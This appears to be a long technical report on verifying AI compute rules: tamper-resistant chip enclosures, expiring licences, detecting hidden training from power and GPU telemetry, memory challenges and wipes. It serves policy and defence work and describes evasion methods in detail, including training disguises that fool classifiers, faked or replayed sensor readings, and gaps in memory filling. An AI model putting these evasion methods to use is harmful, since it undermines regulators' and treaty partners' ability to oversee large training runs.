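| New device | Designers can put security and auditing first | Takes years to build into a chip, and is easier to disconnect if added later |

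They favour the network card for a project that doesn't have the chipmaker's help. Amazon already fits its own network cards in Nvidia's racks. Encryption also takes less computing power there. By their estimate, encrypting the traffic between an H100 and the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's own, compared with about 3 per cent for the fast links between GPUs and 11 per cent for traffic between the chip and its memory.

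The network card would miss much of what the GPUs send one another, because the fast links within a server or rack bypass it. The card could also read the GPUs' memory, but a skilled attacker might be able to fake what it reads, and Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks this access. The chip's own control processors could monitor more, and a firmware update might be enough to use them, but the verifier would then have to trust the chipmaker again.

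### Sealing the chip

A device that enforces rules needs a stronger enclosure than one that only verifies compliance. For verification, tampering only has to leave marks that an inspector will find later, because a covert adversary wants to avoid being caught. Enforcement also has to work against a state that breaks an agreement openly and doesn't care about leaving marks, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker can bypass the rules.

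A device can detect a break-in by monitoring the electrical resistance of a mesh of fine wires embedded in its enclosure wall. A battery keeps the monitoring running if someone cuts the power. If the mesh breaks, the device erases its keys so that nobody can use them to forge its signature. It could also destroy the chip, for example by discharging large capacitors into it.

AI chips are awkward to seal in an enclosure. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure wall without leaving a way in for tools. The chips also break down. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. If nobody may open the enclosures, the owner has to either put spare chips inside them or replace whole units.

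The closest existing products are sealed devices that protect cryptographic keys. Only four had the highest US security rating when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could. Ansari argues that even a state would find it uneconomic to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. By that reasoning, an imperfect enclosure could still protect a cap on large training runs, as long as breaking into one device did not make the others easier to break into.

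### Meters, fixed clusters and expiring licences

Some proposals would do only part of this job, such as a meter on the chip that would only count operations. Ansari describes an earlier design by Petrie that scatters up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and disrupts the chip when the allowance reaches zero. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for good defences. The cheapest meter would use the performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers designed these for debugging, and someone who controlled the firmware could interfere with them.

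Other proposals deal with how chips are connected. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer declare which chips will work together, and that each guarantee processor share its encryption keys only with those chips. If the developer in the example declared 4,000 chips, an extra chip could not read the others' data. O'Gara and colleagues point out that encrypted connections would also help protect the weights from theft, which gives developers their own reason to want such connections.

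Regulators could go further and limit the speed of connections outside an approved group. Ansari discusses a proposal, originally from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to set the limit at 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 for the fast links on an H100. This may no longer be strict enough, because companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between computers on different continents. A link of 1 gigabyte per second could carry all the 16-bit weights of a 10-billion-parameter model in 20 seconds, and one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only every 38 minutes.

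An operating licence is a signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or slows down, in one version to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. An owner could block a shutdown signal, but can't forge a renewal. The licence doesn't have to arrive over the internet, so the method also works for chips that owners keep offline for security.

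The length of the licence determines how quickly a regulator can stop a chip. A chip with a three-month licence could run for up to three months after the regulator decided to stop it, while a weekly licence would mean much more work for honest owners. The chip also needs a secure clock, because if it measured only its own activity, an owner could leave it idle and save the permitted time for later.

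Representative Foster's licensing plan belongs to this group. Unlike the Chip Security Act, it could disable a smuggled chip, which would work only until its licence ran out. The plan would not affect chips already in China, because their owners would have no reason to install the necessary firmware.

### How close are working devices?

Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Cloud billing records, export controls and physical inspections are available now. Software location checks need some engineering. Meters on the chip, flexHEGs, off-switches and licences enforced by hardware all need research. Apart from inspections, the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are mostly in this last group. The ratings are Ansari's judgement of the published literature, and secret projects may be further along.

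Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and others that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more years to reach enough of the world's chips. If chipmakers began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that this may be too late, because the mechanisms are easiest to impose while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. He expects that leverage to fade between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make such chips and developers spread training over many sites.

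Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic about adding devices to existing machines. They think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could have a system ready for use in two to four years if it proved easy to fit. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres now under construction. That looks unachievable, since Ansari found that nobody had yet manufactured a flexHEG or Petrie's earlier design, or tested either against physical attack.

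Parts of the system already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power draw in detail from outside the chip. In 2025, the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were working on software that uses existing attestation features to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. Petrie and colleagues also cite a prototype that tests a model without showing the weights to the tester or the test questions to the developer. These projects show that some of the record-keeping is practical, but not that a device could withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

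### Could rival states trust the same chip?

The main objection to using such a device between rivals is that either side might suspect whoever designs and makes it of building in a hidden way to spy on chips, shut them down or switch off the count.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state involved in the design could make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack, or design circuits that interfere with one another under conditions only that state knows. They consider such weaknesses very hard to rule out. The manufacturer could also change the circuits without altering the published design. Ansari regards this kind of compromise as a more serious threat than break-ins, because a single change can affect every chip in a production run.

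Experience with nuclear inspections is a reason for caution. Inspectors use seals to show whether anyone has opened a container. Petrie and Aarne note that people have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, and a seal is far simpler than a processor. But nuclear inspectors don't rely on seals alone, and Ansari argues that AI hardware, like seals, should aim to leave evidence of tampering rather than to be unbreakable.

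Supporters reply that the two sides don't need to trust the whole chip. If all data has to pass through the guarantee processor, they can treat the AI chip as a black box and concentrate on that processor, which is smaller. The processor's designers would publish the plans, and each side's experts would study them. Inspectors would then pick finished devices at random, take them apart and compare them with the plans. As with sampled records, a few hundred checks would probably detect changes if one device in a hundred had been altered, but they wouldn't reveal a weakness in the plans that nobody had recognised.

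Petrie and Aarne suggest two further precautions. The first is to use FPGAs, general-purpose chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure is easier to inspect, and the user can arrange the same function in different ways, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant a useful flaw in advance. The second is to install three processors from different manufacturers and accept the answer that at least two of them give. A cheat would need to compromise two processors, but each extra processor is another part that someone could use for sabotage.

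The smaller part may not be simple enough for this to work. A guarantee processor in a network card might have to handle 800 gigabits of encrypted data per second, check samples of a leading AI chip's work and accept updates securely. Each task adds circuits that both sides have to understand. Petrie and colleagues accept that nobody could justify near-total trust in such a device until it had been widely used, and they expect early versions to need physical inspections as well. Other proposals avoid jointly trusted chips by having each side build its own monitoring equipment.

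The objection is much weaker within one country, where the regulator can choose a supplier it trusts. The prover may still cheat. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. But a company has fewer resources than a state and more reason to fear a whistleblower.

### Who controls the power to block chips?

Even a device without hidden flaws would give great power to whoever sets its rules or signs its licences. A government could refuse to renew a critic's licence, or cut off another country's chips during a trade dispute. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that gives one country this power, however well it works.

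Petrie and colleagues would spread the power by requiring several states to approve each new rule. The right number of signatures depends on what the states are signing. Suppose five states take part and a new rule needs four signatures, so no state can impose a rule on the others. If licence renewals also need four signatures, any two states can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But if a renewal needs only one signature, a government can keep its own violators' chips running.

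Another safeguard is a "baseline ruleset", which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. It would always let a chip work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities had approved as safe, even without a licence. The baseline is a real guarantee only if it can't be revoked, which means that nobody could reliably fix a loophole in it later.

The simplest protection is to leave out the ability to block. Petrie and colleagues argue that a flexHEG that only verifies gives governments no new coercive power. It could still make their existing power easier to use, since a government could order companies to hand over signed records of their work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless design could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

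A middle course is for owners to bind themselves. Two states could each lock their own chips to the cap of 10^25 FLOP for a year. Neither could undo a lock early, and each could verify the other's. If both also promised to renew three months before the locks expired, a missed renewal would give the other state three months' warning.

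## Can power draw and other readings tell training from inference?

Nobody has yet manufactured a flexHEG, but the chips in use today produce measurable signals, such as power draw, that vary with the work they do. A verifier could use these signals to enforce a rule that allows inference but limits training. Suppose the developer in the running example finishes its 46-day run and declares that its 4,000 H100s will do only inference from then on. If it secretly trained another model, attestation reports and location checks would not change, but power readings might.

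### Why training looks different

Inference and training both send text forward through the model, but training adds a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter for each token and the forward pass takes about two, so training uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, regard this extra computation as unavoidable however the training is disguised, because a model can't learn without updating its weights.

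But a verifier who sees only the energy doesn't know how much text the chip processed, and inference on three times as much text would use about the same energy as training. Rahman and Tajdari also considered how many operations a chip does for each byte it reads from memory. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 had a ratio within the range typical of training.

The pattern of power draw over time is more distinctive. In a large training run, all the chips compute, exchange results, update the weights and start again in step, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about a second, with power falling by about 30 per cent while the chips exchange results. Inference usually has no such rhythm, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of requests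 changes from one step to the next.

Training also needs to keep more data in memory than inference does. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest adjustment and running averages of past adjustments. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, that is 1,120 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the weights alone. But inference servers often fill spare memory with intermediate results from users' conversations, so a full memory doesn't prove that a chip is training, and checking what the memory contains takes a different kind of test.

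### Classifiers and signature checks

The verifier can turn these differences into a test in two ways. The first is to build a classifier. The verifier records many examples of permitted and forbidden work, labels them, trains a program to tell them apart, and then applies it to the prover's chips. The classifier has to work on chips other than the ones it was trained on, and it may miss a disguise that the verifier didn't think of.

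In a signature check, the verifier records readings from the prover's chips while they do the declared work, and later flags anything that departs from those recordings. It needs no examples of forbidden work. Hidden training would have to look like a particular declared job to escape notice, which is harder than just not looking like training. However, the prover has to declare every kind of work it does. Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which the verifier records the signatures on its own hardware, but those signatures would have to match the ones from the prover's chips closely enough for the check to work.

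### Nine readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the card. Taking these readings once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip. They contain no weights or training data, so a developer risks less by sharing them.

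The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 that the researchers had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. They then used a random forest, which combines the outputs of 400 decision trees, to predict whether the chip was training.

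The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). When Rahman and Tajdari withheld all the data from one GPU model and built the classifier with data from the other eight, accuracy on the withheld model was above 99 per cent. This test was easier because the other eight had run many of the same programs.

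Disguised training was harder to catch. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and rebuilt the classifier with examples of them. A classifier built only from examples of undisguised work missed one of these disguises every time. Once examples of a disguise were added, the classifier caught all further cases. A real verifier would also face unfamiliar disguises, so the researchers withheld each family in turn from the classifier's examples and tested it on that family. It caught 95.2 per cent of cases on average, or 92.2 per cent when the average included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. There were two such families, and the classifier caught 87 per cent of one and only 43 per cent of the other, the lowest rate for any family.

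A regulator could make such attacks harder by keeping its classifier secret. Rival states that jointly designed a monitoring system would both know how it worked, so the lower figures may be more realistic for them.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. This assumption is reasonable when a cloud provider is checking a customer, because the provider controls the software that collects the readings. But an owner under inspection could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work, and an H100's attestation report wouldn't expose this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a protected path from the sensors to the monitoring program, attestation of that program, and signatures that include a fresh random number.

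A meter outside the chip can also detect activity that the built-in readings miss. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during several of the disguises, because they kept the CPU busy.

### Measuring the current from outside

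For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 GPU. The probe measured changes in the current 10 million times a second. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. In practice, the auditor would own the probe, and the GPU's owner could not change its readings through software.

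Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so a slower and cheaper probe might be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. When the classifier had seen examples of every disguise except the one being tested, it caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of them and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. They then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in current when the chip updates the weights, which raised detection of the fourth disguise to between 98 and 100 per cent. But they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the method would catch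 a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would lengthen the 46-day run in the example to between 64 and 150 days.

The inference recordings in this study cover only the stage in which a model reads a prompt, not the stage in which it writes an answer. This gap is significant because the two stages load the chip differently. Reading a prompt depends mainly on processor speed, while writing an answer depends mainly on memory speed.

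In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The classifier built with examples of disguises caught all three runs of hidden training, but it also flagged every window in which the chip was processing prompts as declared. The one built without them flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows but missed one of the hidden runs completely. Kimpson used a different language model and measuring set-up, which may explain some of these errors. A verifier who moved a classifier between sites could face the same problem and would not know in advance which kind of error to expect.

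### A signature check on one H200

Kimpson's method was a signature check. The study recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A program called an isolation forest learned what normal current looked like from recordings of this work alone. It makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to separate one window of the recording from the rest, which is fewer for unusual windows. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows looked unusual.

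For the main test, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, in a day of declared inference. The recording cut off four of them. The monitor found all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds for episodes that set off a new alarm.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, yet Kimpson calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, the 4,000 chips in the example would produce about 25,000 false alarms an hour. Narrowing the range would require a much longer test on honest inference.

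An alarm from a signature check means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. It also flagged a run that performed the steps of training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself establish guilt.

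The check also depends on a trustworthy baseline recording. If the recording omits some of the declared work, the monitor may constantly flag honest activity. If the prover does something else while the verifier is recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the monitor with work they know to be training. They should also spread the recording over several days, because in one experiment a monitor with a baseline from a few minutes of a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

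### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every GPU in the example would take 4,000 probes, and inspectors would have to protect them all from tampering. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied whether a single meter on the building's power supply could be used instead. Their program detects the regular rise and fall in power draw during training and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

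The tests used simulated power data, because measurements from large data centres are proprietary. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It also worked well against most of the eight disguises tested, but the most effective one hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows. When the researchers applied that disguise to a real but very small model, training needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

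A building's power draw can also have a steady rhythm for reasons other than training. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of inference on a large batch of stored documents, which may repeat the same steps over and over. They also found that power management on one A100 produced a regular cycle. Conversely, data centres may install energy storage to smooth their demand for the benefit of the grid, and this could remove training's rhythm before it reached the meter. A second meter between the storage and the chips would still detect it.

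### How many alarms would be false?

A false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how common covert training is. Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips, and 1 per cent of them are secretly training. With the rates that Rahman and Tajdari report, one 30-second window from every chip would produce

true alarms: 1,000 × 0.989 = 989

false alarms: 99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,030

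The classifier would miss only 11 of the 1,000 training chips, but about three out of four alarms would be false. In the study itself, 97 per cent of the alarms were correct, mainly because 62 per cent of the runs were training. The rarer covert training is, the less an alarm means:

| Chips secretly training | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78 per cent |
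| 1 per cent | 989 | 3,029 | 25 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 99 | 3,057 | 3 per cent |

The classifier gives a probability that a chip is training, and the verifier can choose how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a lower threshold than a cloud provider that doesn't want to annoy its customers.

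### Watching for longer

The verifier can count each chip's alarms over a day, which contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. Investigating every chip that sets off an alarm would be impractical, because 98 per cent of chips running only inference would set one off within an hour. If each window's errors were independent of the others, a chip running only inference would set off about 88 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 9. A chip that trained for one hour would set off about 203, and one that trained all day about 2,850. A limit of 150 alarms a day would therefore catch nearly all chips that trained for an hour or more, and almost none that ran only inference.

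But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A chip running an unusual but permitted kind of inference may look like training in every window. In the extreme case, the false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent could mean that the classifier always misclassifies the same 3.06 per cent of chips doing permitted work and never misclassifies the rest. The same 3,030 chips would then set off alarms all day, and counting alarms would not distinguish them from chips that were training. The verifier would have to investigate each kind of work once and add it to the examples of permitted work.

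Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long training runs that used their most effective disguise. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window, a building with no hidden training would set off about three alarms a day, so they combined the evidence from successive windows and set the test to flag no more than about one such building in a thousand. The test caught 44 per cent of the disguised runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped however long the test continued, because their rhythm was equally hard to detect in every window. Longer monitoring therefore helps a great deal against most hidden training, but not when a disguise defeats the sensor.

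### Larger clusters and more determined opponents

None of these studies measured a real cluster as large as those most AI rules cover. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU. Kimpson's model had about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the model in the example. Large clusters may be easier to monitor because their chips have to exchange results constantly. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several GPUs. But real data centres serve many users at once, which the study didn't test. It also covered only Nvidia GPUs, so we can't tell from its results whether the method would work on Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips.

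The evaders in these studies were also limited. In each study, the researchers who built the detector also designed the disguises. Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the classifier's inner workings in only one of their five rounds. They wrote their disguises in PyTorch, a standard AI programming tool, and did not try to change how the chip carries out individual operations. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the evader knew exactly how their detector worked, but they tested the disguises only one at a time. In Kimpson's study of the signature check, the disguises did not adapt to the detector. A government that practises on a copy of the monitoring system, as in Cankaya's worst case, might do much better. Rahman and Tajdari have published their code and invited others to try to defeat the classifier.

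Many agreements would also allow some training, such as fine-tuning or small experiments. A detector that reports only "training" would flag this permitted work, and the verifier would still need to know how much computation the training used. Power readings are a poor guide to the amount of computation because the energy per operation depends on the number format and even on the values being processed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured a roughly 25-fold range in energy per operation on an A100.

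As a result, a prover can do extra work while using no more energy than the declared work could plausibly need. The study demonstrated this with hidden work equal to 41 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. It calculated that a verifier with an accurate power meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 116 per cent of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a shorter, faster number format. If the verifier could also observe the chip's clock speed, repeat the declared work on its own hardware and make some further assumptions about the hidden work, the limit would fall to about 6 per cent. No method of observing the clock is ready for use, according to the study.

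## How can unused memory and spare processing power be accounted for?

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* shows that power readings can miss hidden work, and that the more declared work a machine does, the more hidden work they can miss. Hidden training needs free memory to hold the model and free processor time to adjust it. A verifier can try to leave little spare capacity for undeclared work by filling the memory with data it has chosen or keeping the processor busy with set tasks.

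### Why free memory matters

Suppose the developer in the running example now serves its 70-billion-parameter model to users from servers with eight H100s each. Each server has 640 GB of HBM, and the weights take up 140 GB, which leaves 500 GB free. Training a model of the same size takes about 1,120 GB, so the free memory of three servers could hold a secret training run.

If random data from the verifier took up 450 of the 500 GB, the developer would have to spread the same training run over 23 servers. But at 16 bytes per weight, the remaining 50 GB is enough to train a model with about 3 billion parameters, so filling the memory limits the size of a hidden model but doesn't rule out hidden training. The developer could also keep some of the data in the server's ordinary memory or on its disks and copy it into HBM when needed. Although this would be slower, a thorough verifier has to fill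 the ordinary memory and disks too.

### The memory challenge

Cankaya defines a memory challenge as a timed question that a machine has to answer about its own contents. To check that no memory is free, the verifier would:

1. Establish how much memory the machine has.
2. Send enough random data to fill it. Random data can't be compressed, so the prover can't store it in less space.
3. Ask for randomly chosen blocks at unpredictable times, and start a clock.
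4. Compare each answer with the data it sent, and reject any answer that is wrong or late.

The sampling formula from the first section applies here. If the prover has deleted 5 per cent of the data, 100 questions will reveal it with a probability of 99.4 per cent, but the probability falls to 63 per cent if only 1 per cent has been deleted. On one H100, 5 per cent is 4 GB, enough to train a model with 250 million parameters.

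Filling the memory takes much longer than asking the questions. A rack of 72 chips with 192 GB each holds 13,824 GB. A link of 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB per second, would take about 18 minutes to fill it.

A verifier can also use the challenge to check that a machine holds the data its owner claims, such as the weights of the declared model. Cankaya suggests that devices on the network could hash the questions and answers, so the verifier would not see the weights.

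### Telling one machine's memory from another's

A prover could delete the random data and fetch each requested block from another machine. It could also recalculate the data on demand. The verifier therefore needs a time limit that only a machine with the data in its own memory can meet. Cankaya gives approximate reading times:

| Location of the data | Time to read it |
|---|---|
| The server's own ordinary memory | 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds |
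| Another server's memory, over a fast network | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| One of the fastest solid-state disks | 3 to 6 microseconds |

Fetching data over the network adds a delay of only a microsecond or two. In a well-tuned system, the network card's delay varies randomly by about a tenth of that, so Cankaya expects the difference to be measurable. But this assumes that the timing device sits at the server's network connection, because further away, variable delays in the network switches could hide the difference. The example would therefore need 500 devices, one for each server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of telling one server's memory from another's by timing answers over a network.

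Earlier software checks mostly avoided this problem by putting the timer close to the memory. Cankaya describes Memory-printing, a 2010 scheme that filled a device's free memory with random data, so that any hidden program had to use slower flash storage. Its designers preferred to use a SIM card inside the device to time the answers, because network delays varied too much. SAGE, a 2023 scheme, ran a calculation that occupied all of a GPU's processors and timed it from an enclave on the same server. TrustCheckpoints needs a trusted microcontroller with its own link to the device. In a hostile data centre, inspectors would have to install and guard such a timer in every server.

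The verifier could instead set up the test so that it doesn't matter where the answer comes from. It could disconnect a server from its neighbours during the test, or fill every connected machine at the same time so that none has room for another machine's data.

### Wiping memory between jobs

Filling a machine's memory also erases its previous contents. A hidden training run has to keep its half-trained weights from one day to the next. If inspectors wiped the whole cluster every week, and the weights could not leave over the network, the run would have to start again each time.

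The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing such wipes, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. A full rack, including its disks, would need about 500 terabytes of random data, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo therefore has the machine generate the data itself from a short seed that the verifier supplies. A prover could then cheat by leaving the memory free and recalculating only the blocks the verifier asks for.

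To prevent this, each block of data, called a label, depends on other labels:

L(n) = H(n ∥ L(p_1) ∥ … ∥ L(p_k))

Here H is a hash function, n is the label's number, and p_1 to p_k are the numbers of the labels it depends on. A prover who has deleted a label has to recalculate the labels it depends on, then the labels those depend on, and so on. The test is secure if

q < γ

where γ is the smallest number of hashes needed to recalculate a deleted label and q is the number the prover can do within the time limit. Amodo's server processor did 40.9 million hashes per second, which is 40,900 in the assumed limit of 1 millisecond. The firm set γ to 65,536.

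This security takes a lot of computation, because only labels that are hard enough to recalculate can stay in memory, and the machine has to calculate many easier ones along the way. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 GB) takes 4.4 billion labels, but with a single large network of labels the machine would have to calculate 9.1 trillion, which would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many small sections, each just difficult enough to satisfy q < γ, is much faster. From tests on a server with H200s, Amodo estimates that wiping the processor and GPU memory of one server in Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. This figure corrects the original post, which left out part of the requirement to use only hard labels.

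Disks are much slower. Amodo's test disk had an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged only about 160 when the firm filled it. At that rate, the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 server could take more than 24 hours to fill. A weekly wipe lasting 24 hours would take up 14 per cent of the developer's computing time, compared with 0.4 per cent for one lasting 43 minutes. Amodo plans to study writing to several disks at once and keeping storage separate from the servers.

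A wipe also can't cover all of a machine's memory, because the operating system and drivers need some of it. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, Amodo's program overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. For AI servers, samdorey expects less than 1 gibibyte to be left over. Across the 500 servers in the example, that could still add up to more than 500 GB, and the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model need only 140 GB. The operating system would occupy much of this space, but inspectors would still have to check what else was in it.

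Amodo's time limit of 1 millisecond is also long enough to fetch data from another server hundreds of times. Inspectors would therefore have to wipe all connected machines together, since a prover could otherwise move the hidden weights between them. The wipe might have to include network switches, which also have memory.

### Puzzles for untrusted machines

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied what a verifier can learn when it trusts neither the server nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a task that is easy to check, and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. The researchers tried four kinds of task on two GPUs, an H100 and a much smaller and older T4:

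| Task | What it occupies | GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a number whose hash is below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 | Larger language models on the same GPU delayed the answers more |
| Do a long chain of squarings, each starting from the last result | General-purpose cores | T4 | Solving times were much more regular, and other work still delayed them |
| Solve a puzzle built on multiplying large tables of numbers | Tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI | H100 | Larger models delayed the answers more |
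| Hash 60 GB of stored random data | HBM | H100 | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory |

The first three tasks could account for spare processing power. The verifier makes them hard enough that a GPU can keep up only by devoting an agreed share of its capacity to them. If λ is the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second, the average solving time must be at most 1/λ seconds.

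The hash search needs many repetitions because it depends on luck. Its solving times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the average. The average solving time over n puzzles therefore has a relative uncertainty of 1/√n, or 5 per cent for 400 puzzles. Even then, a slowdown of 10 per cent would be only two standard deviations from normal. The chain of squarings needs fewer repetitions because its times vary much less.

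Multiplying tables of numbers suits AI chips best, and the verifier can check the result without repeating the multiplication. To check whether A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. In exact arithmetic, a wrong C passes each round at most half the time, so the five rounds that Monfared and colleagues used would let a wrong answer through at most one time in 32. For tables the size of theirs, with 32,768 rows and columns, five rounds of checking take about 2,000 times less computation than the multiplication.

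A prover could send the puzzles to another machine. The researchers accept this if the other machine is the same model of GPU. That seems reasonable for a limit on total computing power, since a developer with a secret H100 could train on it anyway. But cheaper hardware could solve the puzzles while the H100 trained a model, so the tasks rely on things that GPUs do unusually well. The researchers also propose using the rounding errors typical of each GPU model as a fingerprint, but they don't claim that this is secure.

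Interpreting a late answer is harder. Declared inference also delays the puzzles, so the verifier has to know how much delay the declared work should cause. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed violations. They tested the puzzles alongside ordinary language models, but not alongside training disguised to avoid delaying them. The results show that timing carries information about what a GPU is doing, but they do not yet show that a verifier could base an accusation on it.

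### Keeping the service running

In ten-minute tests with a language model running, all three processor tasks noticeably increased power use and took up memory. The hash search and the squarings also slowed the model. The memory test ran only at random moments, on average once a minute, and had almost no effect on power or speed.

However, the memory test keeps its 60 GB occupied all the time. That leaves 20 GB on an H100, so the 140 GB of weights in the example would need at least seven chips instead of two, and seven would leave no room for users' conversations. A verifier could reserve less memory, but that would leave more for a cheater to use.

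It would be better to let the declared work fill the memory and challenge that data instead. This is fairly simple for the weights, which don't change during inference. But the intermediate results from conversations change with every token, and the verifier would have to repeat the computation to know the right answer. During training, the weights also change at every step. According to Cankaya, finding a challenge method that covers enough kinds of data to allow mostly normal operation is an open problem.

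Researchers have also sketched "memory exhaustion protocols", which would turn full memory into a formal guarantee. Let F be a set of computations that the prover must not do. The protocol is secure if, for every computation f in F,

Pr(the verifier reports the prover | the prover computes f) ≥ p

where p is a probability close to 1. The definition makes an exception for the permitted computation, but it is still too strict. An honest run of a language model also produces the results of its middle layers, which could count as separate, forbidden computations.

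A cheat can also make some use of memory that is already full. In "catalytic" computing, a program temporarily alters the data stored there, uses it to help with a calculation and then restores the original contents. Proving that memory is full therefore doesn't rule out such calculations, although the technique is probably of little use for training.

For an idle machine, such a protocol could work much like the memory challenge, with questions so frequent that the machine can do nothing else. For a machine doing permitted work, the protocol would disguise the work's own data so that it looked random and the prover could not compress it. This requires program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works, but obfuscation would be far too slow for a language model. The security of this version is also only conjectured.

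### Idle chips and slack in declared work

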